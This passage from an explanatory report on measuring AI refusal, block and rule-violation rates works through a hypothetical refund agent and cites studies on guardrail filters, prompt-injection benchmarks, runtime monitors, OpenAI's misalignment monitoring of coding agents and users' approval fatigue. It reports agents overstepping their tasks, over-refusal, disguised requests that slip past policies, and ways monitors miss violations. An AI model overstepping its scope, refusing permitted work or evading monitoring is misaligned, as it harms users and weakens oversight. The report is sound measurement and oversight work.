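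Replies that decline and then comply raise the measured refusal rate, because a phrase list counts them as refusals. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow company rules when customers disguise a prohibited request. Among the failures of proprietary models, 61% to 65% contained a refusal followed by the prohibited content. A phrase list would have counted most of these failures as successful refusals.

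Handing a request from one model to another creates a different error. The first layer records a block and the second records an answer, so an operator who counts only the first layer will overestimate how many customers went without help. Each request's record needs one final outcome, a note of the hand-over and the version of the model that wrote the reply.

### Which total to divide by

Suppose that on one day, the system rejects 2,000 of the agent's 100,000 requests for being too long, and the input filter blocks another 3,000. The model reads the other 95,000 and refuses 1,900. The output filter then blocks 950 draft replies. All of these rates are correct:

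| Count | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 refusals | 100,000 requests | 1.9% |
| 1,900 refusals | 95,000 requests that reached the model | 2.0% |
| 5,850 refusals and blocks | 100,000 requests | 5.9% |
| 7,850 refusals, blocks and overlong requests | 100,000 requests | 7.9% |
| 1,200 refusals to share other customers' data | 1,500 requests for it | 80% |
| 1,000 conversations with at least one refusal | 40,000 conversations | 2.5% |

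Rejections for length should have their own counter because the length limit is unrelated to policy. At Uber, 2.1% of a sample of 23,738 prompts exceeded the filter's limit, and the system rejected them before filtering. Counting them as policy blocks could easily double a low block rate.

Counting refused conversations instead of refused requests gives a lower total when customers try again. If a customer rewords a refused question four times in the same conversation and is refused each time, that counts as five refused requests but only one refused conversation.

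The layers also affect each other's rates. If a stricter input filter blocked 1,000 of the requests that the model used to refuse, the model's refusal rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.0%, but the same customers would still go without an answer. An operator who watched only that rate might conclude that the model had become more permissive.

### The same refusal rate from good and bad enforcement

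Suppose two systems each receive the same 1,000 requests, half of which are prohibited.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests refused | 480 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Permitted requests refused | 20 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Refusal rate | 50% | 50% |
| False-allow rate | 4% | 40% |
| False-refusal rate | 4% | 40% |

The refusal rate is identical, but B makes ten times as many errors of each kind. A coin toss would also refuse half the requests, with error rates of 50%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are prohibited, $a$ the false-allow rate among them and $f$ the false-refusal rate among permitted requests, the refusal rate is

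$$R = \pi(1-a) + (1-\pi)f.$$

The operator can observe $R$ but not the three quantities on the right. A rise in $R$ could mean that the system is correctly refusing more prohibited requests, wrongly refusing more permitted ones, or receiving a different mix of requests.

Models that refuse more harmful requests often refuse more harmless ones too. *Measuring Refusal Quality* cites a comparison of 25 models by OR-Bench, a test of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The comparison found a rank correlation of 0.878 between the models' refusal rates for toxic prompts and for these harmless ones. The models are now old and the prompts were synthetic, so the exact figure may not apply to current systems. The correlation still shows why an operator shouldn't treat a high refusal rate as a sign of safety.

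When every request is known to be permitted, the refusal rate is an error rate, because every refusal is a mistake. Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 such requests from students defending computer networks in an official US competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. An operator who saw only the overall rate would have missed how often the models refused users doing some of these tasks.

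The models refused students more often when they stated that they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these mentions, the rate fell to 13.7%. A company that writes "this customer is authorised" into its agent's instructions therefore shouldn't assume that false refusals will fall.

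Even when every request is prohibited, the refusal rate doesn't measure how much harmful output gets through. Quan and colleagues sent 631 requests for toxin designs to 32 models and measured how often a response contained a protein sequence that computer checks rated as both plausible and toxic. Across the models, this share was almost uncorrelated with the refusal rate (−0.05). GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, but about 24% of each model's responses passed the checks.

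Differences in ability explain much of this result. Some models that refused nothing produced biologically meaningless sequences, so their compliance did little harm. High refusal rates were still informative, because for the five models that refused more than 90% of requests, no more than 1.1% of responses passed the checks. The checks were computer predictions, not laboratory tests, so they don't show that any sequence would work. For the refund agent, the comparable step is to record the amount refunded in each false allow, since a wrongly approved £5 refund matters much less than one for £4,000.

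### Uber's allow and block rates

Uber uses a filter to keep each agent to its job. For every agent, the company maintains a list of permitted requests and replies (an allowlist) and can add a list of prohibited ones (a blocklist). A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, compares each customer message with the lists before the agent receives it, then checks the agent's reply. Uber tracks the allow and block rates for each agent.

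Before a new list takes effect, Uber runs it as a shadow policy on a sample of live traffic, without affecting customers. Staff examine cases where its decisions differ from the active policy's. If the results are good, Uber enforces the new list on a limited scale before making it fully active.

Allow rates, block rates and disagreements between policies are useful for finding cases to investigate, but Pal and colleagues warn that they are not estimates of false blocks or false allows. Suppose the active policy blocks 50 of 1,000 requests, the shadow policy blocks 60, and they disagree on 20. Exactly one policy is wrong in each of those 20 cases, but the count doesn't show which. Both policies may also have made the same mistake on some of the other 980 requests, and the count doesn't include those errors.

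To measure errors directly, the team built a benchmark called PAGE for four kinds of agent, which handle office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. The main test has 1,004 messages that the filter should allow and 996 that it should block. The second group includes attacks and harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a banking agent to book a hotel. The paper's counts of decisions give these rates:

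| What the filter had to work with | Share of all messages blocked | False allows | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 39.2% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 46.7% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Revised allowlist | 49.3% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist alone | 29.8% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 52.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The blocklist alone did worst because it described attacks rather than the agent's job. It caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of out-of-scope requests. A company can describe fairly well what a banking agent is for, but it can't list everything the agent shouldn't do.

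Adding a blocklist to the revised allowlist blocked 73 more messages, 27 correctly and 46 wrongly. An operator watching only the block rate could have mistaken the increase for better enforcement. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A bank might accept 46 more wrong blocks to stop 27 more bad requests, while a shop might not.

The team revised the allowlist after studying its errors on this benchmark, which could have exaggerated the improvement. They therefore repeated the exercise, using one half of the data to revise the list and the other to test it. On the test half, the false-allow rate was 11.0% with the first list and 4.8% with the revised list, which is good evidence that the gain was real. But the labels came from the same allowlists that the filter used, so the test shows how well the filter applies a list, not whether the list covers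 everything customers legitimately need.

A separate test shows how much a false-block rate can depend on how messages are labelled. It added 180 messages that combined a permitted request with a prohibited or out-of-scope one, such as "Refund my kettle and send me my neighbour's address". The filter blocked 92.2% of them. If these messages are labelled as ones to block, the false-block rate across the benchmark is 3.6%. If they are labelled as ones to let through, so that the agent can deal with the permitted part, the rate is 17.1%, even though the filter's decisions are the same.

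Pal and colleagues report that the filter on Uber's live agents wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of permitted interactions and lets through fewer than 2% of those it should stop. They don't state how many reviewed interactions these figures are based on. At a 1% false-block rate, a sample of 200 permitted requests would contain only about two errors, so it is hard to judge how strong the claim is without knowing the sample size.

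### Do models enforce a company's own rules?

Uber uses a separate filter, but many companies simply write their rules into the model's instructions. Choi and colleagues tested this approach with invented policies for eight organisations. For example, a carmaker's chatbot could discuss the company's warranties but not its competitors. The researchers generated 5,920 requests, including permitted ones that looked prohibited and prohibited ones in disguise. These are the ranges of the average scores for the seven models in the main results:

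| Kind of request | Share handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Plainly permitted | 97.5–99.8% |
| Permitted but looks prohibited | 79.7–96.6% |
| Plainly prohibited | 13.0–39.6% |
| Prohibited and disguised | 3.3–20.5% |

The abstract gives 13–40% as the range for disguised requests, but the detailed results show that this was the range for plain ones. The models therefore did even worse on disguised requests than the abstract suggests. They handled permitted requests well but enforced prohibitions poorly, so a company that tested only permitted requests would have found almost no problems.

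The scoring may make the models look somewhat worse than they were. A response to a prohibited request counted as correct only if it explicitly refused and followed the policy. A chatbot that ignored a question about competitors and described its own company's cars would fail, even if it revealed nothing forbidden. But such harmless answers probably don't explain most of the low scores, because the researchers' analysis of failures on disguised requests describes only violations. GPT-5, which had the lowest score on disguised requests, ran with minimal reasoning.

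Choi and colleagues also put a small model in front of each chatbot to block prohibited requests. This raised the share of plainly prohibited requests handled correctly to about 97%. The paper's text reports a similar result for disguised requests, but its table shows only 54% to 61%. The share of permitted look-alikes handled correctly fell to between 35% and 38%.

For GPT-5, the score on these look-alikes dropped from 96.6% to 37.2%, so the filter must have stopped at least 59% of them, but it stopped no more than about 54% of the disguised prohibited requests. So on the hardest cases, it blocked legitimate customers more often than rule-breakers. The block rate would have risen sharply, but much of the increase would have come from false blocks.

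Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, found a similar weakness in 20 open-weight models acting as 21 specialised agents. On average, the models failed to refuse 12.24% of plainly off-topic questions and 70.72% of those reworded to look relevant. The team reports the acceptance rate for relevant questions ($AR$) separately from the refusal rate for off-topic ones ($RR$), then combines them in a harmonic mean:

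$$OS = \frac{2 \times AR \times RR}{AR + RR}$$

The combined score improves on the raw refusal rate because a model that refused everything would score 0. But it can hide important differences. Mistral (24B) and Qwen-3 (235B) had similar scores, 79.96 and 77.77, but made different errors. Mistral refused 27% of the relevant questions, while Qwen refused only 1% of them and answered 71% of the disguised off-topic ones. A company choosing between them would need both error rates.

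### What a model claims to refuse

A model's own account of which requests it refuses is a poor substitute for counting refusals. Mittal asked four models to state their policies for 45 categories of harmful request, then compared those policies with 47,496 test results. The consistency score, the share of testable predictions that matched the model's behaviour, was 0.245 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.294 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 0.545 for GPT-4.1 and 0.800 for o4-mini. In most cases where a model violated its stated policy, it had said it would always refuse but then complied.

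The highest score went to o4-mini, partly because it refused so many requests. In the same tests, it refused every valid item from OR-Bench, whose prompts are meant to be harmless. The score also leaves out 13 of the 45 categories, for which o4-mini gave no testable policy. A model can therefore follow its stated rules consistently and still make many false refusals.

Another weak point is that the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, was one of the four models under test, although Mittal describes it as external to them. It therefore interpreted its own stated policies and judged some of its own responses. This could have affected DeepSeek's score, but it can't explain the large gap between GPT-4.1 and Llama.

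Counting refusals can also miss a policy that works without them. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied political censorship in nine open-weight models from five laboratories. In one model family, outright refusals fell to zero while "narrative steering" (answering with a slanted account) rose to its maximum. Counting only refusals would have suggested that censorship had ended.

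The refund agent could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If it answered every complaint about late refunds by praising the company's service, its refusal rate would be zero, but customers would learn nothing about their refunds. The operator would have to read the answers to notice the problem.

### Checking both the refused and the allowed requests

To estimate error rates in live traffic, reviewers need random samples of both the requests that the system stopped and those it allowed. Let $N_S$ be the number stopped and $N_A$ the number allowed. If $u$ is the share of stopped requests that were permitted, and $v$ the share of allowed requests that were prohibited, then

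$$f = \frac{N_S\,u}{N_S\,u + N_A(1-v)}, \qquad a = \frac{N_A\,v}{N_A\,v + N_S(1-u)}.$$

Suppose the refund agent and its filters stop 6,000 of 100,000 requests. Reviewers read 200 of the stopped requests and find that 30 were permitted, so $u$ is 15% and there were about 900 false refusals. They also read 1,000 allowed requests and find five that were prohibited, which suggests about 470 false allows. The false-refusal rate is about 1% of permitted requests, and the false-allow rate is about 8% of prohibited ones.

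If the reviewers had read only the refused requests, they would have found none of the false allows. The estimate of false allows is also much less certain, because it is based on five cases. A 95% interval would run from roughly 150 to 1,100.

Campbell and colleagues concluded that their reported refusal rates were upper bounds because their phrase list flagged more refusals than people did in a check of 200 responses. But the list had flagged half of those responses, compared with only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample overrepresented flagged responses. In the sample, 65 of the 100 flagged responses and five of the 100 unflagged ones were real refusals. If the same shares applied to all 2,390 responses, there would be about 189 real refusals among those flagged and 105 among the rest. The total of 294 is almost the same as the 291 the list counted, so the overall reported rate may not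 be an upper bound.

At Uber, a stronger model judges unlabelled interactions without seeing the filter's decision, so it can't simply follow the filter. People then review cases where the two disagree, plus a sample where they agree. The sample of agreements can reveal mistakes that both models make, which look normal and would be missed if people reviewed only suspicious cases.

### Sending requests with known answers

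Random samples contain few examples of rare violations, so the operator can also send the live system test requests whose correct outcome is known. For example, the company could send the refund agent 100 permitted and 100 prohibited requests each day from test accounts, with the payment system set up so that no money moves. If the agent refused five of the permitted requests, the false-refusal rate on the test would be 5%.

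Test requests should pass through every layer that a customer's request does, because a filter or a line in the instructions can change the outcome. They can also reveal a broken filter. If the output filter stopped running, the block rate would fall, which could look like a day with fewer bad requests, but the prohibited test requests would also start getting through that day.

Test requests need their own label in the decision record so that they can be excluded from the ordinary rates. If the model refused 100 test requests a day, those refusals would add about 5% to the 1,900 real refusals in the earlier example.

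The results describe the test requests, not customer traffic, and can depend heavily on wording. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B correctly refused 37% of plainly prohibited requests but only 4% of disguised ones. An operator therefore needs several versions of each request and has to replace them over time. Uber tests a policy change on different examples from those that prompted it, since a policy written to fix particular examples will do well on them.

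## How can rule-breaking in an agent's actions be counted?

An agent can break a rule and then write an acceptable reply. Suppose the refund agent swaps two digits and refunds £35 on order K-2017, which belongs to another customer. It then looks up the right order, K-2071, refunds the £40 and writes "I've refunded £40 for your kettle". The reply is true and within policy, so the output filter approves it and a count of replies records an allowed request. The mistaken £35 refund appears only in the trace.

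The operator therefore has to count either tool calls or whole traces. Checking each call on its own is enough to enforce a limit on the size of a refund, but some actions are forbidden only because of what happened earlier in the trace. The choice of unit also changes the rate. If one trace in a hundred contains one forbidden call and each trace has ten calls, the operator could report violations in 1% of traces or 0.1% of calls.

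### Five counters for actions

| Counter | What it counts | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Denied calls | Calls that a rule or reviewer stopped before they ran | Calls attempted |
| Confirmation requests | Calls that waited for a person's decision | Calls attempted |
| Approvals | Confirmation requests that the person accepted | Confirmation requests |
| Out-of-scope actions | Calls that ran but went beyond the assigned task | Calls that somebody checked |
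| Alerts by severity | Traces that a monitor flagged at each level | Traces monitored |

Some companies now use a second model to decide on calls that would otherwise wait for a person, and its approvals should be counted separately. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can touch. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. It therefore approved 99.0% of the actions it reviewed, while 99.93% of all actions ran. A denial doesn't mean that the task failed, since the agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

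One persistent agent can also produce many denials. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews risky calls. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, three denials in a row or 20 in a session stop the agent and bring in the user. An operator who sees 20 denials should check how many sessions they came from.

Approval counts can mislead because one approval can cover many calls. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. If more users chose the second option, the number of approvals would fall while more calls ran without a person looking at them. The log should record how much each approval covers and link later calls to the approval that allowed them.

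Out-of-scope actions are the hardest to count because the agent may have permission for every one of them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The refund agent would make a similar mistake if a customer asked when a replacement kettle would arrive and it issued a refund instead. No permission rule would stop that refund, so a person or an LLM judge has to compare the agent's actions with the request.

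Severity levels need written definitions, or two reviewers will rate the same alert differently. Anthropic has used a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company.

### Four kinds of rule

Some violations can be found with formal rules, which leave no doubt about what counts. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, took traces that other researchers had recorded and ran them through MonPoly, a program that checks a log of events against a logical formula. They distinguish rules by the information needed to apply them:

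| What the rule depends on | Example for the refund agent | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| One call | No refund may exceed £200 | The call and its arguments |
| Earlier events | The agent may refund an order only after a lookup has shown that it belongs to this customer | The trace so far |
| Elapsed time | A refund over £100 needs a staff approval less than 24 hours old | The trace with reliable clock times |
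| The meaning of text | The agent must not promise compensation that the policy doesn't offer | A person or model that can interpret the reply |

In logic, the rule about earlier events is

$$\square\,\forall o.\ \bigl(\text{refund}(o) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{owned}(o)\bigr).$$

The square means "at every point in the trace", $\forall o$ means "for every order $o$", and the diamond means "now or at some earlier point". The monitor records $\text{owned}(o)$ when `find_order` returns order $o$ under this customer's name. The mistaken refund produces this trace:

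| Step | Event | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `issue_refund(order="K-2017", amount=35)` → success | Reports a violation, since nothing has shown who owns K-2017 |
| 2 | `find_order(order="K-2071")` → kettle, £40, this customer | Records owned(K-2071) |
| 3 | `issue_refund(order="K-2071", amount=40)` → success | Finds the record from step 2 and raises no alarm |
| 4 | "I've refunded £40 for your kettle" | Nothing, since the rule doesn't cover replies |

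The £200 limit would have allowed both refunds. If the monitor had run before each call instead of after it, it could also have stopped the first refund. The monitor would raise the same alarm if K-2017 did belong to the customer and the agent had only skipped the lookup, so it counts breaches of procedure, whether or not the payment was wrong.

The rule is only as reliable as the history it reads. Kekatos and colleagues recommend trusting a fact only if a lookup the agent actually made returned it, because other people can write the text in a message. In their replays, this requirement didn't change the share of attacks caught or the share of harmless runs flagged.

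In a rule with a time limit, the diamond has a time window. The formula $\blacklozenge_{[0,24]}\,\text{approved}(o)$ is true only if somebody approved order $o$ within the past 24 hours, so the same refund could pass at noon and break the rule the next evening.

### What the monitors caught

The team wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. They tested the rules on three public collections. AgentDojo contains runs with text planted to divert an agent from its task, STAC contains chains of ordinary-looking tool calls that end in a harmful one, and R-Judge contains safe and unsafe agent records.

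| Rule | Traces | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general rules | STAC | 71.8% of 483 | No harmless traces in the set |
| Five general rules | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 70.1% of 1,931 | 29.3% of 123 |
| Five general rules | R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |
| Any transfer without approval | AgentDojo banking, GPT-4o | 79.2% of 576 | 44.0% of 25 |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | AgentDojo banking, GPT-4o | 70.0% of 576 | 24.0% of 25 |

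For AgentDojo, the harmful traces are successful attacks. Two other monitoring programs flagged exactly the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly, which is good evidence that the software applied the rules correctly but doesn't show that the rules were right.

On AgentDojo, a list of forbidden tool names would have given the same result as the general rules. AgentDojo's user sends one message and then leaves the agent to work alone, so the traces contain no approvals, and the rules fired on every action of a risky type. In banking, where legitimate tasks also move money, the five rules together flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. If the monitor flagged the refund agent's harmless requests at the overall rate of 29.3%, it would flag more than 29,000 of them a day. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing traces to review, but not for blocking.

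Approvals appear in traces when the agent has someone to ask. In τ-bench, a test with airline and retail tasks, the agent must get the user's confirmation before it changes anything, and 52.5% of 1,980 traces contained explicit permission before the change. An operator could use the general rules as intended if the agent asks for confirmation and the operator logs the answer.

The rule about unknown payees uses the account history properly, firing only if no earlier record contained the payee. This condition can only remove alarms, so false alarms were certain to fall. Across many models, it removed false alarms from 75 of 700 harmless banking runs. With GPT-4o, it also lowered the detection rate by about nine percentage points.

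A monitor also has to fire in time. In the successful AgentDojo attacks, one of the five rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases and at that call in another 17.7%. But these figures come from replays of finished runs, and a live agent might act differently after being blocked.

The evidence for the other two kinds of rule is thin. None of the three collections records clock times, so the team wrote its own logs to test rules about elapsed time. In one log, a data export 12 hours after the user's consent passed, while one after 48 hours broke the rule. This confirms that MonPoly handles time correctly, but does not measure how often such violations happen. The method does not cover rules about the meaning of text, which explains its poor result on R-Judge. Most of R-Judge's unsafe records involve problems such as leaked private information or bad advice, which leave no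 distinctive pattern of calls.

### Violations that the text doesn't reveal

Even a reviewer who reads the whole trace can miss a violation if the fact that makes it one is stored elsewhere. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files is a staffing document that only human resources and managers may see. Neither its name nor the folder listing mentions the restriction, so the agent shares it.

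They built 60 risky cases of this kind and 60 similar safe ones. The cases involve restricted documents, contacts who have left, and confidential material that an agent has read earlier and then includes in a message to an outsider. Three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5 mini) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) attempted all 120 cases, and people reviewed the 600 traces. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. Each also broke it in two to eight of the 60 cases designed to be safe, by doing something the designers hadn't expected.

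The instructions told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised these numbers. Adding the company's general rules to the instructions cut the violation rate in the risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. The rate fell to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. A model given the rule about staffing documents still has to guess which files are staffing documents.

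Wu and Gong then compared two detectors on the original traces. The first searched the visible content for signs of sensitive material, such as sums of money or the word "salary". The second, Sentinel, had access to stored facts about the people and documents. Before an action runs, Sentinel works out what would change, such as who would receive a file, and checks the result against seven rules. One rule is that every recipient must be an active contact.

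| | Content inspection | Checks against stored facts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.8% | 93.0% |
| Sensitivity | 40.1% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 96.1% | 98.2% |

Content inspection was nearly always right when it raised an alarm, but it missed three in five violations, so precision alone would make it look excellent. The comparison favors Sentinel, because the content detector was a simple list of patterns and not a commercial product, while Sentinel had every fact it needed. The same team also wrote the cases and the rules. On the other hand, ten of Sentinel's 37 misses were requests for clarification, which the scoring treated as allowing the action, although a person might have stopped some of those actions.

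Real company records have gaps, so the researchers also deleted some of the stored facts at random. With complete records, Sentinel caught every violation in this test, which was better than its result in the main test. It caught 86.8% on average when 90% of the people and documents were still on record, and 51.6% when half were. It raised no false alarms throughout. A falling count of violations could therefore mean that records such as the staff directory are out of date, rather than that agents are breaking fewer rules.

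The refund agent could have the same problem if the company's fraud team had frozen a customer's account and `find_order` didn't return that fact. The conversation, the calls and the reply would all look normal. To count refunds to frozen accounts, the operator would have to compare the agent's log with the fraud team's list of those accounts.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) reports the largest published count of this kind. A monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the agents' full traces, including their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. It sorts suspicious cases by severity, and people review the more serious ones within 30 minutes. Over about five months, the system monitored tens of millions of traces and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many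 of them from deliberate tests. It raised none at the highest level.

If "tens of millions" means 20 million, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 traces. This ratio isn't a rate of misbehaviour, because the tests inflate the number of alerts, some alerts may be false, and the count leaves out whatever the monitor missed. OpenAI put coverage at 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with the gap mostly in unusual or local set-ups. That gap would leave about 20,000 of 20 million traces unread, and they may not resemble the rest.

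OpenAI describes problems such as agents trying to upload files to the public internet. It attributes much of the behaviour to agents being too eager to finish the user's task, and found no real cases of sabotage. The lack of alerts at the highest level is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have recognised such a case.

OpenAI's main evidence on that point is that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported independently, plus problems that nobody had reported. This shows that the monitor can detect the kinds of misbehaviour that people notice, but it doesn't measure the monitor's sensitivity. If employees noticed only the 20 most obvious of 100 violations, a monitor that caught those 20 and ten of the other 80 would flag everything the employees noticed while missing 70% of the violations.

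Agreement between employees and the monitor can overstate the monitor's sensitivity, because employees don't come across a random selection of violations. Both tend to notice a deleted folder but may miss a subtle change to a file. Planted violations of varying difficulty are better evidence, because the operator knows how many there were. Monitoring with more than one model also helps, since a monitor can share the agent's blind spots.

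In September 2026, OpenAI extended the practice to customers. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra announces misalignment monitoring for all external use of the model with tools, which requires significant computing power. The overview gives no alert counts from this monitoring. It reports that Astra's chain of thought is less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In a simulated comparison, Astra received roughly half as many higher-severity flags as Sol. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better, but a less useful chain of thought would tend to reduce the number of flags too.

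### Do high approval rates show safe agents or inattentive users?

Where a person has to confirm an action, the operator gets a human judgement on every request, but the answer is nearly always yes. Anthropic at first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

Most of those prompts were probably for harmless, routine commands, so careful users would have approved most of them too. Let $b$ be the share of prompts that are dangerous, $c$ the share of dangerous prompts that users reject, and $e$ the share of safe prompts that they reject. The approval rate is

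$$A = 1 - [\,b\,c + (1-b)\,e\,].$$

Suppose 1% of prompts are dangerous and users reject 2% of the safe ones. Users who caught every dangerous prompt would approve 97.0% of all prompts, while users who caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones would approve 97.9%. An operator could hardly use the approval rate to tell these groups apart, although the second group approves most of the dangerous prompts.

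In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The experiment is strong evidence that people miss dangerous prompts, but the exact rate may not apply to ordinary users. The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't damage their own files, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify making auto mode the default. Its earlier test had a less favorable result, with the classifier missing 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9%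 to 30%.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests they do pay attention to some requests. But people can reject a plan because they want something else, so the two rejection rates aren't directly comparable.

Other studies also suggest that attention fades. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes practitioners who clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. Their approval rate rose over time by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot, 3.8 for Devin, and no more than two for Codex and Cursor. Among people who had reviewed changes from several agents, it rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points for Codex, Copilot and Devin. These similar rises fit a change in the reviewers better than an improvement in one agent,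 though all the agents could have improved at once.

Some permission prompts, such as "Run setup.py?", also give people too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

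In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who decided on every action separately approved 40.3% of the out-of-scope actions.

Another group first set standing rules in plain language for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group saw 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but its rate of blocking overreach was 20 percentage points lower. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that ran, a person had approved 133. Approval therefore can't be used as the label for whether an action was within scope, and a system that learned its permissions from past clicks would also learn these mistakes.

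A second model's approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Trębacz and colleagues report that their automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of real traffic, but users had approved all of those requests, so the rate shows that the reviewer rarely gets in users' way. To test safety, they used artificial cases of agents overstepping, and the reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of them.

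The company with the refund agent could test its staff in the same way. It could insert a refund that clearly breaks the rules, with the payment switched off, once in every few hundred confirmation requests and count how many staff reject it. It should also record how many requests each person had already handled that day, since the average rejection rate for a shift could hide a sharp drop towards the end.

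## How accurate is a rate that comes from an imperfect detector?

Counts of hallucinations, refusals and rule-breaking actions usually come from detectors that make mistakes, so the rate on an operator's dashboard can be several times the true rate. An operator who knows the detector's false positive and false negative rates can correct the measured rate with simple algebra. But when true cases are rare, a small mistake in those error rates can make the corrected rate badly wrong.

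### How a 2% hallucination rate becomes 6.5%

Suppose 2% of the refund agent's 100,000 daily answers contain a claim that the company's documents don't support. The detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Sound answers | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

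The flagged rate is 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. Precision is 1,600 out of 6,500, or about 25%. If $\theta$ is the base rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, the flagged rate is

$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-c).$$

The first term counts hallucinations that the detector catches, and the second counts false alarms. Even if the agent stopped hallucinating, the detector would still flag 5% of its answers. If the hallucination rate doubled to 4%, the flagged rate would rise only from 6.5% to 8.0%.

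The flagged rate can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For this detector, the errors cancel out at a true rate of 20%, where there are 4,000 false alarms and 4,000 missed hallucinations.

Most violations that operators worry about are much rarer than that, so false alarms distort the measured rate more than missed violations do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the daily share of views that go to prohibited content. If that share is 0.1%, wrongly flagging 0.1% of permitted content makes about half of all detected violations false. Missing a tenth of the real violations would lower the count by only a tenth.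 Pinterest therefore tunes its automatic labeller mainly to avoid false alarms, while keeping sensitivity above a set level.

### Working back to the true rate

The flagged-rate formula can also be written as $p = \theta(s+c-1) + (1-c)$. Subtracting $1-c$ from both sides and dividing by $s+c-1$ gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}.$$

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the refund agent, it gives $(0.065+0.95-1)/(0.80+0.95-1) = 0.015/0.75$, which is the true rate of 2%.

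The correction needs a detector that is better than guessing. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the correction's denominator is zero if the detector flags true cases and sound ones equally often. The flagged rate would then be the same whatever the true rate was.

Even a good detector can give a badly wrong answer if the operator is slightly mistaken about its specificity. These are the estimates from the same 6,500 flags:

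| Assumed specificity | Assumed sensitivity | Estimated hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
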